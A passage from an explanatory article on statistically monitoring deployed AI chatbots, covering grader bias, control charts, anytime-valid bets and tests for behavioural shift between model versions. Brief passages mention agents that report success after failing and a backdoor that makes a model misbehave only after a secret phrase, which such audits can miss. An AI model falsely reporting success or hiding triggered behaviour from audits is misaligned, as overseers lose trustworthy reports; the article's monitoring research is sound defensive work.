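Monitoring adds a further problem, because the company wants to reuse its labels for months while the failure rate may be changing. Prediction-powered inference, an alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction, can fail in this situation. In its simplest form, it adds the average difference between human and AI labels to later AI results. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software for this method, which also works for scores that are not simply pass or fail.

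The chatbot's grader flags 1% of answers when 2.5% are failures, a difference of 1.5 points. If the failure rate later doubles to 5%, the grader will flag 1.5%. Adding the old difference gives 3.0%, so the company would miss most of the increase. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 5%, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. Prediction-powered inference works well with fresh labels from the period the company wants to measure.

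A grader's sensitivity and specificity may also change when the company replaces the model behind its chatbot, even if the grader stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one AI grader scored 0.53 when it judged one model's answers and 0.18 when it judged another's. In one of the paper's comparisons, using the same correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

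The same can happen when a company compares its chatbot before and after an upgrade. Suppose the upgrade lowers the failure rate from 5% to 4%, but the new model's style leads the grader to flag more good answers by mistake, so its specificity falls from 98% to 96% while its sensitivity stays at 80%. The share of flagged answers rises from 5.9% to 7.0%. If the company corrects this share using the old specificity, it will conclude that the failure rate has risen to 6.5%. It therefore needs new human labels after every change of model.

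Adding more AI graders has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, a second grader checking the 10,089 flags in the example of rare failures would confirm 81 real failures and only about 100 false ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine graders from seven model families and found that together they were worth about two independent ones. Asking the same grader repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

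### Answers that fail together

The calculations so far also assume that outputs are independent of one another. In practice, answers in the same conversation share a user and a topic, so they tend to fail together, much as a spell of warm air affects a whole run of a surveyor's readings. If each group contains m outputs and the correlation within a group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

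design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the chatbot's 10,000 daily answers come from 1,000 conversations of ten answers each, with a correlation of 0.2 between answers in the same conversation. The design effect is 2.8, so the 10,000 answers carry as much information as about 3,600 independent ones. The standard deviation of the number of flags rises from 10 to about 17. A day with 130 flags instead of the usual 100 is no longer significant. With the same design effect, neither is the rise in refusals from 10.0% to 10.1%.

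Real evaluations show effects of this size and larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors that allow for such groups. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the usual one. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 responses to repeated prompts carried as much information as 407 independent ones. The effect was largest in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Allowing for the groups raised its margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, because a model that got one question about a rule right usually got the others right too.

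The human labels used to test a grader can also come in groups, such as several answers from the same conversation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) considers a grader that is right 90% of the time on 400 labelled texts, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups. The margin of error is 4.3 points if the texts come in groups of 10 and 9.3 points in groups of 50. A company should therefore spread its labels over many conversations, with only a few answers from each.

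With only a few groups, even the adjusted margins can be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, propose a related model that also estimates each question's difficulty.

Grouping also affects what a failure rate means. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines a safety test in which a model answered each of 328 prompts five times. The developer reported that 4 prompts, or 1.2%, had produced a failure. But users receive individual answers, and the published figures don't show how many of the 1,640 answers failed. The share could be anywhere from 0.2%, if one answer to each of the four prompts was bad, to 1.2%, if all five were. A company that sets a limit of 1% must therefore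 say whether it means 1% of prompts, answers or conversations.

Miller recommends giving two models identical questions and comparing their scores question by question, which can make the comparison more precise. Hard questions lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared effect. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by half. Users ask a deployed chatbot different questions every month, so a company that wants this advantage has to send the chatbot a fixed set of questions itself.

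## Checking again and again without constant false alarms

A crew that surveys a dam twice a year runs few tests. Continuous monitoring repeats the test every day, hour or minute, and each repeat is another chance for a false alarm.

Suppose a company tests the number of flagged chatbot answers once a day at the 5% level, and the underlying rate never changes. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Tracking more metrics increases the number of false alarms. A company that checks 100 independent metrics every hour makes 2,400 comparisons a day. Even if it raises an alarm only when a metric is more than three standard deviations from its baseline, which happens by chance 0.27% of the time, it will get about six false alarms a day.

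### Run length instead of an error rate

If monitoring never ends, any fixed chance of a false alarm per check will eventually produce one, and making each test stricter only delays it. Engineers therefore describe a monitoring system by its run length, the number of checks before an alarm sounds. If the checks are independent and each has a false alarm probability p, the average run length with no real change is 1/p. For daily checks, this average is 20 days with a 5% test and 370 days with a test at three standard deviations.

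The average run length is easier to plan with than an error rate. A team that can handle one needless investigation a year needs an average of at least 365 days between false alarms. Run length also measures how quickly a procedure detects a real change, because the average number of checks between the change and the alarm is the detection delay. A good procedure detects real changes quickly while keeping the average run between false alarms long.

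The time to the first false alarm varies widely around its average. With an average of 370 days, there is an 8% chance of a false alarm in the first month, and half of all first false alarms come within 256 days.

### Adding up small deviations

The Shewhart chart is the simplest tool for repeated checks. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* dates it to 1931 and describes its purpose as separating expected variation from variation with a specific cause. An analyst plots each new value and raises an alarm if it lies more than three standard deviations from the baseline. In the opening example, the grader's baseline is 100 flagged answers a day with a standard deviation of 10, so a count above 130 or below 70 raises an alarm.

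Because the analyst judges each value on its own, a small, lasting change takes a long time to detect. If the average daily count rises from 100 to 110, the count still exceeds 130 on only about 2% of days, so the alarm takes 44 days on average to go off.

The cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, finds such changes sooner by adding up the deviations. After each measurement the analyst calculates

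new sum = max(0, old sum + y − k)

where y is the number of standard deviations by which the measurement exceeds the baseline. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the analyst wants to detect. While nothing has changed, subtracting k keeps pulling the sum back to zero. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a limit h. A second sum, with the sign of y reversed, watches for falls.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through 15 simulated measurements with a baseline of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh, the true average rises to about 56.5. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum develops like this:

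| Measurement | Value | Standard deviations above baseline | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm sounds at the twelfth measurement, the fifth after the change. A Shewhart chart gives no alarm, because none of the 15 values exceeds 65. The highest value, 60.7, came before the change.

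The chapter also compares average run lengths for shifts of different sizes:

| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | Cumulative sum | Cumulative sum with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 checks, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart, and it also gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster than the ordinary cumulative sum for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so many analysts run both. The head start, which starts the sum at h/2 instead of zero, is useful after a repair. If a company has just tried to fix its chatbot and the fix failed, it will find out sooner.

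These charts cover only the first stage of the two-stage rule. For the second, a company needs the size of the change. The chapter gives a formula for estimating the new average from the cumulative sum, which gives 55.2 in the example. The sum was last at zero after the first measurement, so the estimate includes six measurements from before the change and is too low. A company should collect more data after an alarm before it compares the size of the change with its limit. It could also choose a larger k so that small shifts rarely set off the alarm. This is similar to the tests with a built-in tolerance in the next section, but simpler.

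### Control charts for satellite positions

Surveyors use the same charts on satellite positioning data, because a receiver on a dam or bridge produces a continuous stream of coordinates. *Detection of Displacement Shifts by Control Charts in GPS Monitoring* tested both charts on simulated and measured coordinates. Both detected large displacements, but only the cumulative sum chart detected small ones that persisted.

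*Monitoring Quality for the GPS Coordinates in Real Time* states that cumulative sums work well for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. If the receiver's coordinates have a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, that means movements of 2.5 to 10 millimetres. According to the paper, the surveyor also needs to know roughly what size of shift to expect, since k depends on it.

A cumulative sum adds up the persistent errors in satellite positions as if they were movement. One remedy in *Monitoring Quality for the GPS Coordinates in Real Time* is to model how each error depends on the previous one, subtract the predictable part and chart the rest. The run lengths in the table assume independent errors, so a surveyor who skips this step will get more false alarms than those run lengths imply.

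### Waiting for a second bad day

Waiting for several exceedances in a row also reduces false alarms, as in the three-reading rule for dams. Suppose a company acts only if its count of flagged answers is above a limit on two consecutive days, and chance alone puts the count above that limit on 5% of days. If the days are independent, the average time between false alarms rises from 20 days to 420. A lasting rise of one standard deviation takes about 19 days to detect, which is slower than the cumulative sum but faster than the Shewhart chart, both of which also detect falls.

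The rule prevents far fewer false alarms if the days when the count exceeds the level come in clusters, as they might when a news story brings a week of unusual questions. If the count still exceeds the level on 5% of days, but half of those days are followed by another, the average time between false alarms falls from 420 days to 78.

Pestana and Brilhante (2025), in *A digital pheromone-based approach for in-control/out-of-control classification*, describe such a failure at a potato chip factory. Sensors record eight oil temperatures during each two-minute frying cycle, and a Shewhart chart tracks their average. They calculate that two averages in a row should fall outside the limits by chance about once in 229 days of production. Yet this happened on January 2, 2025, a day when nobody stopped production.

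Correlation between readings probably explains much of this, though Pestana and Brilhante attribute it to messy data. Consecutive temperature readings had a correlation of 0.634. If that correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, the average of eight readings varies 1.8 times as much as it would with independent readings. About one cycle in ten would then fall outside the limits by chance, and two consecutive cycles would fall outside on the same side about three times a day.

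Waiting for several consecutive values to exceed the limit reduces false alarms only if this rule replaces the one that raises an alarm for a single value. Some analysts keep the single-value rule and add alarms for patterns, such as a long run of values on one side of the baseline. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that these added alarms detect small shifts sooner but make false alarms far more frequent.

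### A bet against the baseline

Statisticians have also developed tests that people can check as often as they like. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys these methods, many of which work like a bet.

Suppose a company's grader normally flags 1% of answers, and the company wants to know whether the share has risen to 2%. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1. Every flagged answer doubles the stake, and every answer that passes multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the share is still 1%, the average multiplier is

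0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

so the game is fair. A gambler who grows rich is evidence that the share has risen.

Ville's inequality states that in a fair game, the chance of a stake of 1 ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If a gambler planned to stop at 20 and got there more than 5% of the time, they would leave with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So if the company raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, even if it checks after every answer for years. A test with this guarantee is called anytime-valid. An ordinary 5% test, repeated after every new answer, would eventually give a false alarm.

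If the true share is 2% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after a little over 800 answers on average.

The guarantee holds however often the company checks, but only if the baseline is right. If the grader's normal rate is 1.2% rather than the assumed 1%, the gambler has an advantage even when nothing has changed, which can cause a false alarm. Answers that fail together can also cause false alarms, so the company could bet on only one randomly chosen answer from each conversation.

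A single bet is also a poor way to detect a late change, because the stake shrinks until the change occurs. If the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and the share doubles after 30 days without change, the gambler needs about 24 more days to reach 20.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet at every observation and adding up all the stakes. An e-detector is a running total of this kind. In the chatbot example it starts at zero, and after each answer the company calculates

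new total = multiplier × (old total + 1)

The gambler pays in 1 per answer and, if nothing has changed, holds on average no more than the total paid in. The alarm sounds when the gambler's holdings reach 1/α, so by then the gambler must have paid in at least 1/α on average. The average run length is therefore at least 1/α answers.

A threshold of a million keeps false alarms at least 100 days, or a million answers, apart on average. If the share then doubles, the alarm takes at most about 3,600 answers on average, or just under nine hours, whether the change comes in the first week or the tenth year. Using the largest stake instead of the total gives a form of the cumulative sum chart, because multiplying stakes is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

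The method works even when the data don't follow a bell curve. Shin and colleagues applied it to the score differences in eight seasons of games by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, assuming only that no game would end with the teams more than 80 points apart. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, it detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. This should help with AI graders, whose scores usually lie within a fixed range but rarely follow a neat distribution.

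### Rarely ever, or rarely on average

A guarantee on the average time between false alarms still allows a false alarm eventually. A company might prefer a guarantee that it will probably never get one. Shin and colleagues show that an e-detector can provide this if the gambler divides a single unit among all the bets instead of adding a new unit for each one.

For example, the bet that begins at the nth answer could have a stake of 1/(n(n + 1)). These stakes add up to 1, so an alarm at 20 again keeps the chance of ever getting a false alarm to at most 5%. But later bets start with less money and take longer to win. The alarm takes about 5,500 answers, or 13 hours, if the share of flagged answers doubles after one day, and about 8,500 answers, or 20 hours, if it doubles after 300 days.

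The delay grows slowly, but it has no upper limit. The guarantee on the average seems the better choice for a service that may run for years and has staff who can look into an occasional false alarm. The stricter guarantee suits an alarm that automatically shuts the service down.

A rule can also have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm on the first day half the time, and otherwise after 2,000 days, has an average run length of about 1,000 days. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors prevent this. With a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t checks is at most t/b. In the chatbot example, the threshold of a million limits the chance of a false alarm on the first day to 1%.

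### Watching a hundred metrics

The company with 100 hourly metrics makes 72,000 comparisons in a 30-day month. To get only one false alarm a month, it can apply a Bonferroni correction and test each metric at a level of 1 in 72,000, which raises the threshold from 3 standard deviations to about 4.35. With the higher threshold, a sudden rise of 3 standard deviations in one metric takes about 11 hours to detect instead of two.

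Such a high threshold also relies heavily on the assumption that the metric follows a bell curve. For a metric that averages one flagged answer an hour, the standard deviation is about 1 and the alarm sounds at six flags in an hour. Random variation produces six or more flags over 80 times as often as the bell curve predicts. For rare failures, the company should calculate the threshold from the distribution of counts instead.

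Correlation between metrics doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it bunches them together. If one grader supplies all 100 metrics, an update to that grader could set off dozens of alarms within an hour.

Many companies would rather limit the share of their alarms that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that the strictest form of this limit is impossible if false alarms are certain to occur eventually. If no metric has changed, every metric a company reports at its first alarm is a false alarm, however late that alarm comes.

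One proposal is to divide the error by the expected length of monitoring, a ratio called error over patience. Suppose a company wants at most 10% of the metrics it reports to be false alarms, on average, when it expects to monitor for up to 1,000 hours before reporting. It must keep the ratio at or below 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001. That limit also guarantees an average of at least 10,000 hours before the first false alarm if nothing changes.

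Dandapanthula and Ramdas achieve this by running one e-detector for each metric. With 100 metrics, the company reports a single metric if its total reaches a million, but it reports ten together if each reaches 100,000. So each metric needs less evidence when several change at once. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, cautions that limiting the share of false detections can cause long delays when a change comes late, because the threshold may have risen a lot by then.

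### What false alarms do to people

Hospitals show what happens without such limits. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

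Many of the true alarms were not useful either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. In surveying terms, these changes were significant but below the limit.

Hospital staff who hear too many alarms stop responding to them, a problem called alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites a survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff, in which 78% said that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead staff to disable alarms when they should not.

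Software engineers have similar problems. For *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Over 70% of the systems produced at least 200 alerts a minute on average, and some produced tens of thousands a day without any failure. Yu and colleagues mainly blame duplicate rules and fixed thresholds that ordinary fluctuations can cross. One system had 59,607 alert rules. If each rule ran an independent test once a minute with limits at three standard deviations, chance alone would produce about 160 alerts a minute.

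AI can help filter alerts. *Bian Que* (2026) describes AI agents that help a company run an online service. In the month before the company introduced them, 80% of alerts needed no action. Over the next six months that share fell to 15%, and the total number of alerts fell by 75%. But the agents suppress alerts that they classify as unimportant, and these figures don't show how many of the suppressed alerts pointed to real problems.

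Monitoring AI agents still produces many false alarms. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a program that looks for runs in which an agent reports success but has failed. When the program flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, it catches 72% of these failures, but half of the flags are false. That many false alarms is tolerable if people review the flags, but not if the system acts on them automatically.

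Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, measured false alarms and missed incidents at Microsoft, using incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Of the incidents that automatic monitors reported in generative AI services, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. The monitors also missed more incidents in the AI services, where people, including customers, were the first to report 38.3% of incidents, compared with 13.7% elsewhere.

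Changing the alarm thresholds would ease one problem but worsen the other. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of cloud service, and that it was often users who reported bad answers. A monitor that counts failed requests cannot detect a wrong answer when the request itself succeeds.

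## Tests that allow for harmless change

The control charts and bets in the previous section detect any lasting change from the baseline, however small. But many changes in a deployed AI system do no harm. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an example from US census data, in which a model predicts people's incomes. The inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differ from those in California by similar amounts. The model's error rate falls from 17.1% in California to 14.9% in DC but rises to 27.8% in South Dakota. A test for changed inputs would raise an alarm in both places.

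The two-stage rule allows for harmless change by applying a limit after the significance test. Machine learning researchers have instead included the limit in the test itself. Their null hypothesis is that the failure rate is no more than a chosen tolerance above the baseline, so an alarm is evidence that the failure rate has exceeded the limit. This method adapts the confidence-of-exceedance rule from the discussion of dams for continuous checking.

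### A lower bound above an upper bound

The approach goes back to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Applied to a chatbot, their algorithm has four steps:

1. Label a sample of baseline answers and calculate an upper bound on the baseline failure rate.
2. Add the tolerance to get an alarm line.
3. After each new labelled answer, recalculate a lower bound on the current failure rate.
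4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound is above the line.

A false alarm can occur only if one of the two bounds is wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%. An ordinary confidence bound is enough for the baseline, because the company calculates it once. The lower bound has to be anytime-valid, because the company keeps recalculating it.

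Suppose people label 1,000 baseline answers and find 50 failures. The measured rate is 5%, and the upper bound is 6.5%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the alarm line is 8.5%.

The company can calculate the lower bound by imagining a gambler for each possible failure rate m. The gambler starts with a balance of 1 and bets that the true rate is higher than m. Each failure multiplies the balance by 1 + λ(1 − m), and each acceptable answer multiplies it by 1 − λm, where λ is the size of the bet. If the true rate is m or lower, the balance has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40, so the company can rule out m if it does. The lower bound is the highest rate the company can rule out.

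If the failure rate rises to 12% and exactly 12 of every 100 new answers fail, a bet of λ = 0.45 gives these results:

| New answers labelled | Failures | Lower bound on the failure rate | Alarm (line at 8.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1.8% | No |
| 200 | 24 | 6.0% | No |
| 300 | 36 | 7.3% | No |
| 400 | 48 | 8.0% | No |
| 500 | 60 | 8.4% | No |
| 600 | 72 | 8.7% | Yes |

The alarm sounds after about 520 answers. A single two-stage check would have sounded the alarm after the first 100, because a rise of seven points is significant and larger than the tolerance.

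Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. They blurred the images, shifted them or drew zigzags over them. Only the shift consistently set off the alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest of these changes. This is a good reason to measure harm by the failure rate rather than by how different the inputs look.

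The method needs true labels, and if they arrive late, so does the alarm. If the company uses a grader's labels instead, it is testing the share of answers the grader flags, which can also change when the grader is updated.

### What proof of exceedance costs

The delay depends mainly on how far the true failure rate r lies above the alarm line τ. With well-chosen bets, the gambler's stake grows at an average logarithmic rate of

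h = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

per answer, so it takes roughly ln(40)/h answers to reach 40. Cao proves that h also limits how quickly any other method with comparable control of false alarms can detect the change. The table gives the approximate number of labelled answers before an alarm.

| What the company must show | True rate 12% | True rate 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Rate above 5.0% (no tolerance, baseline known exactly) | 98 | 270 |
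| Rate above 7.0% (two-point tolerance, baseline known exactly) | 230 | 1,300 |
| Rate above 7.4% (same tolerance, 10,000 baseline labels) | 280 | 2,100 |
| Rate above 8.5% (same tolerance, 1,000 baseline labels) | 520 | 23,000 |

The tolerance accounts for only part of the delay. At a true rate of 9%, a small baseline sample adds far more, because it puts the alarm line just below the true rate. If the true rate were 8%, three points above the baseline, the company would probably never get an alarm from 1,000 baseline labels, however long it monitored. Labelling more baseline answers before launch is therefore one of the cheapest ways to speed up detection.

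*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a related test. The false-alarm rate stayed below the chosen level for every shift within the tolerance, and alarms became frequent only when the shift clearly exceeded it.

Detection takes even longer when the change comes late. To allow for a drifting failure rate, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average rate since monitoring began. If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers at a 5% failure rate and then starts failing 12% of the time, this average takes another 10,000 answers to reach 8.5%. They suggest starting a new test at every answer, much as an e-detector starts a new bet. But this guarantees only an average run length, which may be as short as 20 answers at a 5% error rate. The company would therefore need a much stricter error rate, which would make each test take longer to detect a change.

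These delays are hard to accept if a failure can injure someone. In that case, the company could switch to the confidence-of-safety rule, which keeps the alarm on until the labels show that the failure rate is within the tolerance. With 1,000 baseline labels, an unchanged chatbot would need more than 7,000 new labelled answers to pass.

### Comparing two versions of a language model

An average failure rate can hide changes in how an AI system behaves. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) compare whole distributions of scores instead. They call the problem behavioural shift auditing. Their examples are a company that keeps training a model after its safety tests, and a regulator who wants to check through a public interface that a certified model has not changed.

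The auditor sends each prompt to the old model and the new one. A scoring program rates both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts which scores distinguish the two models, and the gambler bets on its output:

new stake = old stake × (1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)) / e^ε

The tolerance, ε, is measured as the largest average difference that a network of this kind could find between the two sets of scores. If the true difference is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most 1 + ε before it is divided by e^ε. Because e^ε is at least 1 + ε, the division brings the average to 1 or less, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. As in the earlier bets, the auditor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

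A larger tolerance divides the gambler's stake by a larger number. Over 100 prompts, a tolerance of 0.0072 halves the stake, while one of 0.076 divides it by about 2,000. The gambler's winnings have to outpace this loss, so a change only slightly beyond the tolerance may never set off the alarm.

Richter and colleagues first tested the method without a tolerance. They removed the safety training from three language models in stages, saving ten versions of each model. For Llama 3, the test detected a change even in the version closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using at most 2,000 prompts. When they compared each model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

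They then trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, all of which made its answers more toxic. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the difference that new sampling settings alone produced in the original model, and the test detected all five changes in every run. The test detected each change less often as they raised the tolerance towards the change's true size. The most toxic model, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. This suggests that developers can't easily guess which updates need an audit.

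One translation experiment set the tolerance at 0.0072, the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt. It compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a model built for many languages, and nearly every run raised an alarm within 100 samples. But Aya 23 translated better, with an average score of 0.297 against 0.168. The statistical test applies the confidence-of-exceedance rule to the size of a change but ignores its direction, so someone has to check whether an alarm means the translations got worse or better.

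The auditor also needs access to the old model. If its maker has withdrawn it, the auditor can only use answers saved earlier and must send the new model the same prompts. The test requires a reliable scoring program, and Richter and colleagues note that nobody yet has a good one for deception. They also warn that the test can miss isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only after a secret phrase. Adding more ordinary prompts won't help, because they won't contain the phrase.

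Some auditors want no tolerance, for instance when they suspect that a service is secretly using a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests for this with a similar bet. The test needed about 28 queries on average to detect a model of a different size from the same family, and about 68 to detect an unrelated model. When only the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) differed, the test gave an alarm within 200 queries less than 1% of the time.

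### Monitoring with few labels or none

Labels are usually the most expensive thing these methods need. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace them with a second model that estimates the monitored model's error on each input. Averaging these estimates works poorly because the second model is often inaccurate, but it may still be able to tell the worst errors from the rest. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use labelled baseline data to choose a cut-off, then monitor the share of inputs whose estimated error exceeds it.

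Some of these flags are false, so the method subtracts the share of false flags in the baseline data. It raises an alarm if a lower bound on the remainder exceeds an upper bound on the baseline share of correctly flagged errors by more than the tolerance. This is again the confidence-of-exceedance rule, but its guarantee holds only if false flags do not become more common after deployment.

On four datasets with thousands of artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The alternative of averaging the estimates detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues judged each method against the alarms it would have given with true labels, so the two methods had somewhat different targets. On census data from different states and years, their method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, though 2% of its alarms were false. All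 these comparisons used a tolerance of zero.

The assumption about false flags can easily fail for a chatbot. In an earlier example, an upgrade lowered the failure rate from 5% to 4% but raised the share of flagged answers from 5.9% to 7.0%. Subtracting the old share of false flags, 1.9%, from both figures gives 4.0% before the upgrade and 5.1% after it, a rise of 1.1 points. With a tolerance of one point and enough data, the company would get an alarm even though the chatbot had improved.

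Monitoring that relies on a poor substitute for labels can also miss a decline. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), language models became less accurate during long conversations, but measures of their answers' coherence and stability did not fall. The failing models gave increasingly similar replies that still read well.

Combining a few true labels with machine labels seems safer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this with prediction-powered inference, collecting fresh true labels at every step to keep the correction up to date. The rest of the method, including the confidence-of-exceedance rule, follows Podkopaev and Ramdas.

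In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model that answered exam questions, using one true label and 15 machine labels per step. From step 200 they added questions that the model could not answer. The average failure rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using the true labels alone, so the machine labels shortened the 250-step delay by only about 30 steps. A stronger labelling model brought the alarm forward to step 450. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a company that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm. Their method also needs some true labels to run.

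Another way to save labels is to buy them only when something looks wrong. Cao shows that if a company labels 1% of answers and uses only past labels to decide when to label more, it must accept an extra delay of about 100 answers in the worst case, because a change can come just after a label. The company can avoid this wait by also watching the inputs, which cost nothing to record, and labelling every answer when they shift. The alarm still depends only on labels, so a harmless shift in the inputs doesn't cause a false alarm. But such a shift can be expensive, because the company may end up labelling almost everything. Cao also uses past results to trigger labelling, in case the failure rate rises while the inputs stay the same.

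### Adapting to new inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a shift in the inputs as harmless if the baseline data still show what errors to expect. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the share of young patients doubles, WATCH counts each young patient in the baseline twice. It then ranks each new prediction error among the reweighted baseline errors. If only the mix of patients has changed, high and low ranks are equally likely, so a gambler betting on them cannot expect to win.

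The gambler can win either because the relation between symptoms and sepsis has changed, perhaps due to a new microbe, or because the new patients are so unlike the old ones that reweighting fails. A second bet on the inputs alone helps tell these apart. If both bets detect a change, the likely cause is an extreme shift in patients. A change in the errors alone suggests a new relation between symptoms and sepsis.

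In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the inputs in a way that did not make the predictions less reliable. An ordinary test for change raised an alarm, while WATCH adapted and did not. When they changed the relation between inputs and outcomes instead, WATCH detected the change after 116 observations on average, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with its tolerance set to zero. Both tests had a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Most of WATCH's advantage disappeared when Prinster and colleagues controlled the average run length instead, with WATCH taking 102 observations and the other test 111.

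WATCH follows none of the three decision rules because it has no limit on the failure rate. With enough data, even a trivial change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can set off an alarm. WATCH can also miss a large rise in the failure rate. For example, a chatbot might fail on 2% of billing questions and 20% of medical ones. If medical questions rise from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall failure rate rises from 3.8% to 9.2%. WATCH would treat this as a change in the mix of questions and raise no alarm, but a test with a tolerance of two percentage points would eventually raise one.

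WATCH also needs true outcomes. Without them, only its betting test on the inputs can run. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) proposes raising an alarm only when the inputs leave an acceptable range. This reduces needless alarms but does not check the answers.

The baseline sample must also stay separate from the new data. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) notes that tests of this kind traditionally add each new observation to the baseline. After a change, the baseline fills with changed data, so later observations look less unusual. The paper therefore proposes a test with a fixed baseline. WATCH stops adding observations once it begins to adapt.

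### Keeping the guarantee when the model is replaced

Companies often replace the model behind a chatbot, which makes a fixed baseline out of date. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, extend the confidence-of-exceedance rule to this case. They study a system that searches documents and returns a set of possible answers to each question. The system fails when the set omits the correct answer.

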